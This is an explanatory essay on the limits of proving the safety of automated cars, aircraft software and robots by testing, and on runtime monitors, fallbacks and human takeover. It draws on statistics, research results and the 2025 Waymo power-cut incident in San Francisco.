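The 95 percent means that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would pass the test at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that a system that passed has a 95 percent chance of having a failure rate below p, because that chance also depends on what people had reason to believe about the system before the test.

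Good systems often fail the test too. A system that fails half as often as the limit allows has a 22 percent chance of passing, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74 percent chance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the version of this test in the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448. A car fails if the hazardous behaviour occurs once within the required distance. The engineers may have to change the car and start a new test, but they can't drive further to make up for the failure, because extra chances would let more bad cars pass by luck. A test that allowed one failure from the outset would need about 4.7/p trials.

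The standard doesn't set a confidence level. Its example uses 67 percent, which reduces the required distance to about 1.1/p but gives a car right at the limit a one-in-three chance of passing.

### Road deaths

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to automated cars. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that automated cars do no worse, a company would need about

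3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

This is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. Suppose the cars' true death rate is 20 percent below the human rate. To have an 80 percent chance of showing that the cars are safer, at the same confidence level, the company would need about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years with that fleet. If the rate were 5 percent below, it would need 215 billion miles. The human rate also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved.

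Less serious events are much easier to study because they happen more often. Reported injuries occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, so a record with none has to cover only 3.9 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show their cars were safe through test driving alone before releasing them. They assumed a fleet of 100 cars, which was larger than any they knew of, but fleets have grown since. If the 3,871 cars in Waymo's construction-zone recall drove nonstop at 25 miles per hour, they would cover 275 million miles in about four months and 11 billion in about 13 years. A large company can now collect useful evidence about deaths, but only after its cars have been driving among the public.

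### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers have a stricter target, which for civil airliners is usually fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that even this target leaves about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly for 30 years. Every aircraft also has several critical systems.

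The zero-failure bound requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to show that one system meets the target. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the average wait to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The wait is more than a million years when testing one copy of the system and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

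Engineers can instead extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as they fix bugs, but faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them removes less risk. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from a command-and-control system whose average time between failures rose by a factor of 3.6 while total testing time rose by a factor of almost 12. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and engineers may need another long run without failures to rule that out. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement of one experimental program to the airliner target and found that just discovering the last bug that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years.

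Faster testing helps with systems that seldom have to act. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls from over a million years to about 16 months by Butler and Finelli's formula. Faster testing helps little with a flight controller, because it handles ten or more inputs every second.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the problem after two decades of progress in computing. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to ask whether they could trust the simulator and the program that checked the test results. Littlewood and Strigini still thought that some requirements were beyond what anyone could demonstrate before operation. But they denied setting a fixed numerical limit, since the strongest provable claim depends on the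 system and the available evidence. In their earlier paraphrase, which some people called a caricature, the airliner software standard of the time required a very low failure probability, acknowledged that nobody could prove it, and then allowed certification by some other, insufficient method.

### Counting new kinds of surprise

Engineers can estimate how much of the world a system has yet to encounter, which a count of failures doesn't show. They can use a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. *The Voice of Optimization* (2018) traces it to wartime work on the Enigma codes.

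Suppose a company logs every surprise, meaning an event its engineers had not planned for, and sorts the surprises into kinds. If the log contains n surprises, and N₁ kinds appear in it exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / n

To see why, we can pick one surprise from the log at random and imagine that it came last. It would have been new only if no other surprise in the log is of the same kind, which is true of N₁ of the n surprises. If the surprises are independent, their order carries no information, so the next one should be new with probability about N₁/n.

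The algebra is short. Let pᵢ be the probability that a surprise is of kind i. After n surprises, kind i is still missing with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the chance that the next surprise is new is

Σᵢ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

In a log of n + 1 surprises, the expected number of kinds that appear exactly once is

(n + 1) Σᵢ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

*Forking* (2026) explains that dividing by n + 1 gives the chance in the first formula exactly. In practice, engineers have only n surprises to count, so their estimate is slightly too high on average, but the difference is tiny in a long log.

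Now suppose that a fleet has driven 10 million miles and logged 1,000 surprises, one per 10,000 miles, and that 300 kinds appear only once. About 300/1,000, or 30 percent, of further surprises will be of a new kind. The fleet will therefore encounter a new kind about every

10,000 / 0.3 ≈ 33,000 miles

If it drives a million miles a week, that is about 30 new kinds in the next week.

As *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) warns, the estimate can vary a lot when the sample is small. With 1,000 surprises, it will usually be wrong by no more than a few percentage points. A guarantee that holds for every possible distribution is much weaker. The bound in *The Voice of Optimization* adds a margin of about

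4.56 × √(ln(3/β) / n)

for confidence 1 − β. For 95 percent confidence and 1,000 surprises the margin is 29 percentage points, so the company could guarantee only that no more than 59 percent of further surprises will be new.

The estimate also depends on how the engineers define a kind of surprise. When police cars driving abreast closed a road in front of a Waymo, the event could be counted as a new kind or as another closed lane. If the engineers group all closed lanes together, few kinds will appear only once and the estimate will be reassuringly low. A sensible rule is to group two events only if a fix for one would also handle the other. By that rule the roadblock was probably a new kind, since the software update for construction zones didn't handle it.

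Not every new kind of surprise is dangerous. If 1 new kind in 50 could hurt somebody, the fleet in the example would encounter a dangerous new kind about every 1.7 million miles. But a system may still mishandle a situation it has encountered once or twice. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the method to also cover situations that a machine-learning system has seen too rarely to handle reliably.

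### The heavy tail

Fixing each surprise after it happens works well if there are few kinds of surprise and badly if there are very many. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrated this with two invented cases in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). In both, an automated car has an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its makers test it for a billion miles. The table adds the Good–Turing estimate for each case.

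| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | All of them, about 10 times each | About 1 percent |
| Miles between surprises after perfect fixes | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |
| Good–Turing estimate at the end of the test | Close to 0 percent new | About 99 percent new |

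If the makers of the two cars save all their fixes for the end of the test, both cars have the same failure rate throughout, so counting failures can't distinguish them. The Good–Turing estimate differs between them because almost every surprise in the second log appears only once. A company could use the estimate to judge whether another billion miles of finding and fixing problems would be worth the money.

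Koopman assumed that all the kinds in each case were equally common, which keeps the arithmetic simple. In a more realistic example, half of a car's surprises might come from 100 common kinds and half from 100,000 rare ones. Fixing what turned up in the first billion miles would remove nearly all the common kinds and roughly double the distance between surprises, to 2 million miles. Fixing what turned up in the next billion would increase that distance by only about 1 percent. A company that extrapolated from the first billion miles would greatly overestimate its later progress.

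A distribution has a heavy tail when very many rare kinds of event together carry much of the risk. Koopman tentatively suggests in his slides that the real world is like this, but the evidence is still indirect. The software faults that each appeared once in 5,000 years fit the pattern, but they were bugs, not events on a road. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) found that one heavy-tailed curve fits human and automated driving in data from several continents, including rare dangerous events. However, a heavy tail in how vehicles behave doesn't show how many kinds of surprise exist.

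The best argument for a heavy tail may be that ordinary things combine in many ways. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a self-driving car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around. Pedestrians, poles and stop signs are all common in training data, but the right action depends on how they combine.

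A car may not need a separate fix for every combination, because a general rule, such as slowing down near people on the road, may make thousands of rare surprises harmless at once. When the tail is heavy, such rules help far more than individual fixes. In a 2018 blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman similarly concluded that if the tail is heavy, fixing the failures found in driving may never make a car safe enough, so the car also has to cope with novelty and detect surprises.

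### Updates, new cities and unnoticed events

All these estimates assume that the future will resemble the record. In particular, they assume that events are independent, that the software and its surroundings don't change, and that people notice what goes wrong. These assumptions regularly fail for commercial fleets.

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that observations are independent, but five of Waymo's six construction-zone incidents in Phoenix happened on the same day. If engineers log them as five separate surprises, that kind of incident no longer counts as seen only once, and the estimate falls even though all five may have come from one set of roadworks. Counting such a cluster as one event would be safer. Mileage has a similar problem, because a thousand cars driving through Phoenix on the same dry afternoon provide only one afternoon's evidence about weather.

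The zero-failure bound assumes that the software doesn't change. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and receives new software every four weeks, so each version covers 20 million miles. If nobody dies, the bound for that version is 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate in 2013. The company can add miles from earlier versions only if it can argue that the updates did no harm. Retraining can also fail to fix the original problem. Koopman cites a 2026 report that a school district tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

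After a software update, a log of surprises may remain more useful than a record of failures, because new software doesn't make flooded roads or police roadblocks more or less common. If engineers log these events whether or not the car handled them well, they can still use the old log to estimate how many kinds they have yet to see, but not how well the new software will handle such events.

**Stable surroundings.** Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could test a program in one environment and use the results to predict its reliability in another. Suppose the fleet with the 30 percent estimate moves a fifth of its driving to a snowy city where 80 percent of surprises would be new to it. If surprises are equally frequent in both places, the share of new ones rises to

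0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 80 = 40 percent

But no one could have calculated the 80 from the old log. Koopman points out that more vehicles driving more miles in more cities will encounter more unusual situations, so a growing company may see more trouble even if its cars are improving.

The Good–Turing estimate covers only the kinds of event that people or sensors can recognise as surprises. If nobody had complained about the Pittsburgh delivery robot, its wait on the kerb ramp would probably never have entered a log of surprises. In a zero-failure test, an unnoticed failure counts as running without failure. Missed events matter little for estimates of deaths, which are hard to miss, but a lot for estimates of near misses and of people who are inconvenienced and don't complain.

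### Starting with what engineers already know

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses no information about a car except its mileage. But engineers have also analysed the design, run simulations and tested the car on closed tracks. Bayesian methods start with a probability, called a prior, that reflects this earlier evidence, and update it as the car drives more miles.

Suppose that before a car goes on the road, engineers have good grounds to believe there is a 90 percent chance that its death rate is 0.5 per 100 million miles, and a 10 percent chance that some undiscovered flaw makes it 5. The fleet then drives 50 million miles without a death. A good car would do this with probability e^(−0.25), or 0.78, and a flawed one with probability e^(−2.5), or 0.08. The chance that the car is flawed is now

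(0.1 × 0.08) / (0.1 × 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.78) ≈ 1.2 percent

The Bayesian engineers can draw a much stronger conclusion than the zero-failure bound, which for the same 50 million miles is 6 deaths per 100 million miles. But much of that strength comes from the 90 percent they started with. If they had started at 50 percent, the chance of a flaw would still be almost 10 percent.

The same method can account for a software update. If the engineers think the update has a 5 percent chance of introducing a flaw of this size, the chance of a flaw rises from 1.2 to about 6 percent. The old miles still provide some evidence, which is better than starting again from nothing, but someone has to justify the 5 percent estimate.

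Very strict reliability targets are hard to confirm by observation. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if observers start with no useful beliefs about a system and see it run for t hours without failing, they should give it an even chance of running another t hours without failing. Observers would therefore have to watch it for a billion failure-free hours to give it an even chance of a billion more. If they want an even chance of a million hours but will test for only a thousand, they must in effect have believed before the test that the system could run for a million.

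*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, describes a Bayesian reworking of Kalra and Paddock's problem along these lines. The post calls this approach more realistic, because nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions first, and mentions later work that allows for changes in the car or its use. It still concludes that strong claims are hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

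Even a prior meant to express ignorance can affect how much test driving is required. Betschinske and colleagues compare a flat prior, which treats all failure rates alike, with Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to rates near zero. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p per mile, a car must drive 3/p miles without a failure under the flat prior, but only about 1.9/p under Jeffreys' prior. Switching priors therefore cuts the required driving by more than a third without any new evidence about the car. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until the field agrees on a standard way to include earlier knowledge.

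### Getting more evidence from each mile

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the amount of driving that ISO 21448's test requires. They found that several were promising but none could fully replace driving on real roads. The car-parts maker Continental funded their work.

The simplest method is to test for the hazardous behaviour instead of the harm. Suppose an emergency braking system is allowed to cause at most one rear-end collision per 10 million miles by braking for no reason. A cautious test counts every false braking as a collision and requires 30 million miles without one. But if only 1 false braking in 200 leads to a collision, the system is allowed one false braking per 50,000 miles, and 150,000 miles without a false braking is enough. The shorter test depends on the 1 in 200 figure, which could change with traffic density or with the braking system itself.

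Engineers can also study near misses. They measure how close each encounter came to a crash, fit a curve to the most extreme cases, and extrapolate to actual collisions. In earlier studies of ordinary driving, this gave estimates consistent with accident statistics and required far fewer miles than the zero-failure test would. But the estimates depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness. The method also works only for dangers that produce near misses first, and a car that usually keeps well clear of other traffic may have none before it first drives into floodwater.

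A third possibility is to test redundant parts separately. If two sensors each miss 1 object in 10,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same object once in 100 million. But if 1 percent of the first sensor's misses have a cause that also blinds the second, such as heavy smoke, both will miss about 1 in a million. Littlewood and Strigini reported that programs written by separate teams for the same task also failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are difficult for everybody.

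Developers who update their software often can replay old sensor recordings through each new version. This can spare them a new road test for every version during development, if they have validated the replay and changed only the software. New or repositioned cameras would still require new driving. A recording also can't show how other drivers would have reacted if the car had behaved differently.

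Other developers list scenarios, estimate how often the car will encounter each one, simulate its response many times, and add up the expected collisions. The truck developer Kodiak uses a related method, probabilistic risk assessment, to estimate how often its trucks will have collisions of different severities. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warned that expensive analyses of this general sort, which support claims that accidents are very improbable, often turn out to be wrong. One likely reason is that the total leaves out scenarios nobody listed, whereas crashes on real roads are counted even if nobody foresaw their cause.

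## How a running system can notice a gap and fall back

Engineers cannot find every dangerous situation by testing, so designers often add a monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the system's assumptions still hold. When the monitor raises an alarm, the system drops its normal task and uses a fallback, such as stopping, switching to a simpler controller or calling a person. This helps only if the alarm comes in time and the fallback is safer than carrying on.

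### Checking stated assumptions

Jackson's lift needs only a simple monitor. When a worn brake lets the car coast too far, the floor sensor switches off again. A monitor could check that the sensor is still on a few seconds after the motor stops, and take the lift out of service if it isn't. This would work even if nobody had foreseen brake wear, because the check would catch the same overshoot from other causes, such as oil on the brake.

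The check also has a gap. If the brake grips too hard and the car coasts only 4 inches instead of the usual 8, it stops 4.25 inches below the floor. The sensor is on throughout that range, so the monitor raises no alarm, and a passenger could trip getting out.

Designers can monitor an assumption in this way only if they have written it down. Krentsel and colleagues recommend keeping important assumptions explicit, monitored and versioned, because hardware, software and working practices all change after a system goes into service.

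Other monitors check whether the system is within its operating domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a neural network that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. The domain required clear daylight, a fully visible runway, and an aircraft within certain ranges of position and angle. The monitor checked only position and angle, because the image dataset had no weather records.

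Dario and colleagues added two more monitors. One measured each picture's brightness, colour saturation, complexity and number of edges, and rejected pictures whose values were rare in the training set. The other compared the network's internal values with those it had produced when it was right. The network was wrong on 20.2 percent of 2,212 test pictures. The table gives the results as percentages of all the pictures.

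| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 4.6 | 15.9 |
| Unfamiliar picture | 4.1 | 15.0 |
| Network's internal values | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| All three together | 9.7 | 31.1 |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected 40.8 percent of the pictures to do it. Rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41 percent of the errors. Among the pictures the monitors accepted, the network was still wrong on 17.7 percent. Monitors like these support more autonomy only to the extent of their small improvement over random rejection. They were deliberately simple, and better ones exist, but Dario and colleagues concluded that the number of needless rejections was still too high for safety-critical use.

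The limits are also hard to set. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, added random noise to the camera images of a driving model and measured how much its planned path got worse. When they pooled all kinds of driving and allowed the error to grow by 15 percent, the limit was a noise level of 50. At junctions and stop signals, the model tolerated 70, the highest level they tried. When it had to edge to the right, it tolerated only 30, though they had just seven clips of that manoeuvre. A monitor with a single limit of 50 would therefore stop some cars needlessly and might stop others too late.

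### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system may also receive an input that breaks no stated limit but is unlike anything in its training data. Researchers call detecting such inputs out-of-distribution detection. A detector gives each input a familiarity score, and the system rejects those that score below a threshold. Raising the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also rejects more familiar ones. To compare detectors, researchers usually choose the threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar inputs.

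Detectors do well at that threshold when the unfamiliar pictures are very different from the familiar ones. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a harder test from ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures in 1,000 categories. They looked for mislabelled pictures and kept 655 whose subjects belong to none of the categories. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish that somebody had labelled as an electric ray. With one strong classifier, the best detector wrongly accepted 1.2 percent of the pictures in an older test of plants, but 65 percent of those in the new test. No combination of model and detector got below 51 percent on the new test.

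*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compared 12 detectors on a more established benchmark, with a different classifier. The best detector accepted 42 percent and 70 percent of the pictures in two sets that resembled the familiar categories. In three less similar sets, it accepted between 15 and 43 percent.

Rozumnyi and colleagues chose their pictures because people had already mistaken them for something else, so a horse on a road might be easier to detect. But many of the omissions that matter in traffic also involve things that are easy to mistake for something else. The police cars that drove abreast to close a road to a Waymo would have looked very much like ordinary traffic.

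One of their experiments helps explain the errors. Some detectors compare a picture with both the names of the known categories and a list of other names, and reject it if it matches the other names better. When the other names came from a general dictionary, eight models accepted an average of 75 percent of the unfamiliar pictures. The average fell to 59 percent when a language model wrote about 19,600 names of things closely related to the known categories. It fell to 14 percent when the researchers supplied the correct names for the unfamiliar pictures, and the best model accepted only 6 percent. The models had enough visual information to separate the barb from the ray, but their lists did not include the barb.

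Even a 5 percent false-alarm rate is high for a system that processes many inputs. Suppose 1 picture in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the detector catches 49 percent of those. In 100,000 pictures, it will catch 49 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise 4,995 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 100 will be correct. A car that stopped for every alarm would stop too often to be usable. Its designers would have to make the detector less sensitive and accept more misses, or find a response to alarms that is much less disruptive than stopping.

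### When to decline to decide

C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters, published a rule for this choice in 1957 and developed it further in 1970. Suppose an error costs c_e, declining to decide costs c_a, and the system's best answer is wrong with probability p. Acting has an expected cost of p × c_e, so the system should abstain when

p > c_a / c_e

Suppose a car has to classify an object as a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian. A wrong answer causes an average loss of 50, and slowing down to request help from a remote worker causes a loss of 1. The car should request help whenever the chance of error is above 1/50, or 2 percent. If the classifier gives "pedestrian" a probability of 95 percent, acting on that answer has an expected loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, so the car should request help. At 99 percent, the expected loss is 0.5, so the car should act.

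The rule is optimal if the probabilities are right, but they can be badly wrong when the correct category is missing. Suppose the object is again a horse, and the classifier's scores for vehicle, bicycle and pedestrian are 6, 1 and 0. The softmax formula turns these into 99.1, 0.7 and 0.2 percent. The calculated chance of error is therefore 0.9 percent, while the real chance is 100 percent because none of the categories is correct. Since the calculated figure is below the 2 percent threshold, the car treats the horse as a vehicle.

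The classifier's p covers only mistakes among its own categories. If u is the probability that an object belongs to none of them, the full chance of error is

u + (1 − u)p

With u at 3 percent, the total for this object would be about 3.9 percent, and the car would ask for help. But the designers need a value of u for each object, not an average from past driving. If 1 object in 10,000 is outside the categories, adding that average to every calculation barely changes the total, and the car still misclassifies the horse. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are meant to estimate u for each object, and the benchmarks measure how often they give a low value to something new.

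### Handing over to a simpler controller

In the Simplex arrangement, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a system has two controllers, one complex and one simple. The complex one performs better but is too complicated to verify. Engineers can prove that the simple one keeps the system safe if it takes over while the system is within a known set of states. A small decision program monitors the system and switches to the simple controller before the system leaves that set. Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* gives the example of the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated normal flight controller and a backup that used control laws based on those of the older 747.

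The switch has to come while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose the complex controller drives a car at v metres per second, and the simple one can only brake, at b metres per second squared. If checking and switching take t seconds in the worst case, and the car holds its speed meanwhile, the decision program must switch when the distance to an obstacle is no less than

v²/(2b) + vt

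A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second, with braking at 7 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.3 seconds, needs 28.6 + 6 = 34.6 metres to stop. A program that switches to the fallback only when an obstacle is 30 metres away can therefore switch correctly and still allow a crash.

For the proof to apply to the real car, the decision program needs accurate measurements, and a fault in the complex controller must not be able to block the switch. The simple controller's assumptions about its environment must also hold. On ice, the car might brake at only 2 metres per second squared and need 106 metres to stop. If the decision program still uses 7, it will switch 34.6 metres from the obstacle, and the car will hit it at about 17 metres per second. Engineers can verify a simple controller more thoroughly than a complex one, but the proof still holds only within the model.

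A controller that always brakes may also leave the vehicle unable to do its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore adds a check on whether the vehicle can still reach its required checkpoints within its remaining budget. Its simulations use a Simplex system as one of the baselines. The added check extends the monitor's protection to the mission, provided that someone has specified the mission.

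### The monitor's own omissions

All these monitors use variables and limits that someone chose. Dario and colleagues' domain monitor had no information about fog, and a decision program with one fixed braking rate has none about ice. Likewise, a monitor for collisions, position and battery charge would probably not have helped the delivery robot in Pittsburgh.

A monitor can still reveal a cause that nobody listed, as the lift's monitor does with oil on the brake. The best way to catch such causes is to predict what should happen next and compare the prediction with what actually happens. *RC-NF* (2026) describes a detector that learns how a robot arm and the objects it handles normally move together, and raises an alarm when their movements no longer fit that pattern. It can respond within 100 milliseconds. Many unforeseen problems, such as a slippery cup or a loose joint, would change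 those movements. But if the arm moves normally and knocks over a glass that isn't among the tracked objects, nothing in the tracked movements would trigger an alarm.

Designers can improve their chances of catching a specification gap by monitoring broad effects as well as particular causes. They still can't detect a gap that leaves every monitored variable looking normal.

### General models as monitors

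A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, may overcome part of this limit. It has learned from descriptions of a vast range of scenes, so it can recognise a horse even if the car's own software has no category for horses. Several groups have tried using one to monitor a narrow system.

Early results depended heavily on how the researchers queried the models. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports tests with models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on a robot that had to close boxes, some of unusual sizes. When the models received a single picture, they raised many false alarms, typically by labeling a run a failure because the robot's time was up. Video gave much better results. A vision-language model combined with a separate check on the consistency of the robot's planned movements caught every failure in this task, with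 false alarms on 13 percent of successful runs.

Driving has been harder. According to *VLM-AutoDrive* (2026), a general model scored close to zero on recognising safety-critical driving events until the researchers trained it for that task. Training it only on multiple-choice questions made it worse at open-ended ones. Designers want a general model for its breadth, but training it for the task may narrow it.

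Speed is another problem. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model as an observer that could hand a car over to a fail-safe system. Without optimisation, the model took about 25 seconds per frame, in which a car at 20 metres per second travels half a kilometre. Compressing the model and speeding up its calculations cut this to about half a second, or 10 metres. In the video tests, however, the model examined a new stretch of video only every 2 seconds, so a hazard that appeared just after one stretch ended could go unreported for 2.5 seconds, or 50 metres.

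Runwal and colleagues argue that half a second is acceptable because the hazards they consider develop over seconds. That seems right for a closed road ahead, but not for a horse that jumps a fence. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out that the time a monitor spends on diagnosis may cause the collision it is supposed to prevent.

Compression also made detection worse in a way that was easy to miss. One compressed version did about as well as the others on still pictures but caught only 10.6 percent of the anomalies on video, so a designer who tested it only on stills would have had no warning. Even on stills, it missed more than half of the damaged roads in one test.

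General models also tend to be too cautious. *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) notes that systems that regularly query a vision-language model for hazards often make robots detour around things that look dangerous but can't harm that robot. A model may have plenty of information about puddles in general but not about how deep a puddle this robot can cross, so somebody still has to supply that requirement.

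Researchers also tend to give the models lists. Runwal and colleagues' final instructions name types of road damage, such as potholes and long cracks. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, asked four models to recognise operating conditions from a fixed vocabulary of 232 concepts. The vocabulary makes answers easy to check and use, and engineers can extend it without retraining a model. But a car that can act only on those 232 concepts cannot use a correct description of anything else.

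These experiments used small models or models from 2024 and 2025. Larger, newer models would probably recognise more, but they would tend to run more slowly inside a car. For now, the most sensible arrangement is probably a fast, narrow monitor for sudden problems and a slower general model for situations that develop over several seconds, with a way to pass on answers outside the expected list.

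### The San Francisco power cut

An alarm's usefulness depends on the response to it, so *RESCUE* (2026) proposes evaluating a robot's monitor together with the interventions its alarms trigger, not only on how well it predicts failures. A fallback operates in the same world as the normal task, and its designers can leave things out of it too. The Waymo that detected floodwater slowed down, but this response was inadequate because the car still drove in.

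On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's designers had foreseen this, so the cars treated dark lights as four-way stops and sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The company had introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment, when it had far fewer cars.

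Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that some traffic lights were dark by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests to remote workers began to far exceed their usual number, and the workers took longer to answer. Some cars waited at junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

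According to the filing, the company's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times between noon and 11 p.m., in an area where 829 of them drove. Not all the stops were at dark lights, and ordinary traffic caused some. More than 96 percent ended when the car drove on by itself. Some reports, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, misreported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

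The smaller number of cars still caused serious trouble. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline, KQED reported. SFCTA's summary of a city hearing lists at least three cars that hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters' way at two fires, including the one at the substation.

In Jackson's terms, the confirmation procedure relied on the assumption that a remote worker would answer promptly. That is reasonable when cars request help at different times and for unrelated reasons, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars request the same help in the same hour. KQED reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. If all 70 were on duty and each request took 30 seconds, they could handle 140 requests a minute. Even a small excess over that rate would cause long delays if it lasted. At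 150 requests a minute, the queue would grow by 10 a minute, and after an hour a new request would wait more than four minutes.

Chow's rule gives another way to describe the problem. Nobody outside Waymo knows what makes its cars request help, but suppose the delay from a prompt answer counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong decision to cross counts as a loss of 200. A car should then request help whenever the chance of error is above 0.5 percent. If the wait grows until the delay counts as a loss of 20, the threshold should rise to 10 percent. A car that keeps the old threshold will go on joining the queue, and each request lengthens the wait for other cars.

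A commentary at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the streets might require moving particular cars first. Stopping can be safe for one car but bad for a fleet. The cause of an emergency can also disable the fallback. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights, and warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block streets after an earthquake or during a fire.

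Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark lights, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. These monitors for the fallback should help with the next power cut. An earthquake might produce a surge of requests about rubble and broken roads, so a general alert on waiting times would cover more cases. Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre, told Insurance Journal (2025) that federal rules should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. More staff would shorten the queue only for cars that still had a connection.

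### People who rarely intervene

Many systems rely on a person to take over when the machine can't handle a situation. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this often works badly. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with the rest, which are usually the hardest. The operator gets little practice at them because the machine does the routine work. People are also poor at watching for rare events, and their attention falls off after about half an hour. When an alarm sounds, operators need time to work out the system's state. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need help, may need the most investment in operator training.

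Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control from the automation when there was no emergency, and they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels between 60 and almost 800 metres in that time. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies, many of them of more urgent situations, and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet.

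The average is a poor guide for a designer because the fallback also has to work for slow drivers. A person who takes over is in effect the backup controller in a Simplex arrangement, so the t in the stopping formula has to include their delay. Drivers who have touched the wheel also may not drive well at first. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to get their steering back to normal.

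Keeping people's eyes on the road doesn't solve the problem either. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for half an hour, after which the car failed to react to a stationary car or a large bag in its lane. Twenty-eight percent of the drivers hit the object, even though they were looking at it. Many had apparently come to expect the car to avoid it. The Uber operator in Tempe was looking at a phone, but a more attentive one might also have waited too long for the car to brake.

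Most of these studies took place in simulators or on closed tracks, where mistakes hurt nobody and participants know they are being watched. Drivers on real roads may therefore do worse, though some will have had far more practice with their own cars. Remote workers, by contrast, answer routine questions all day and probably stay good at them. In San Francisco, the evidence suggests a shortage of available workers rather than of skill. But in a rare event, remote workers may face unfamiliar questions from a city they don't know, with a long queue of others waiting.

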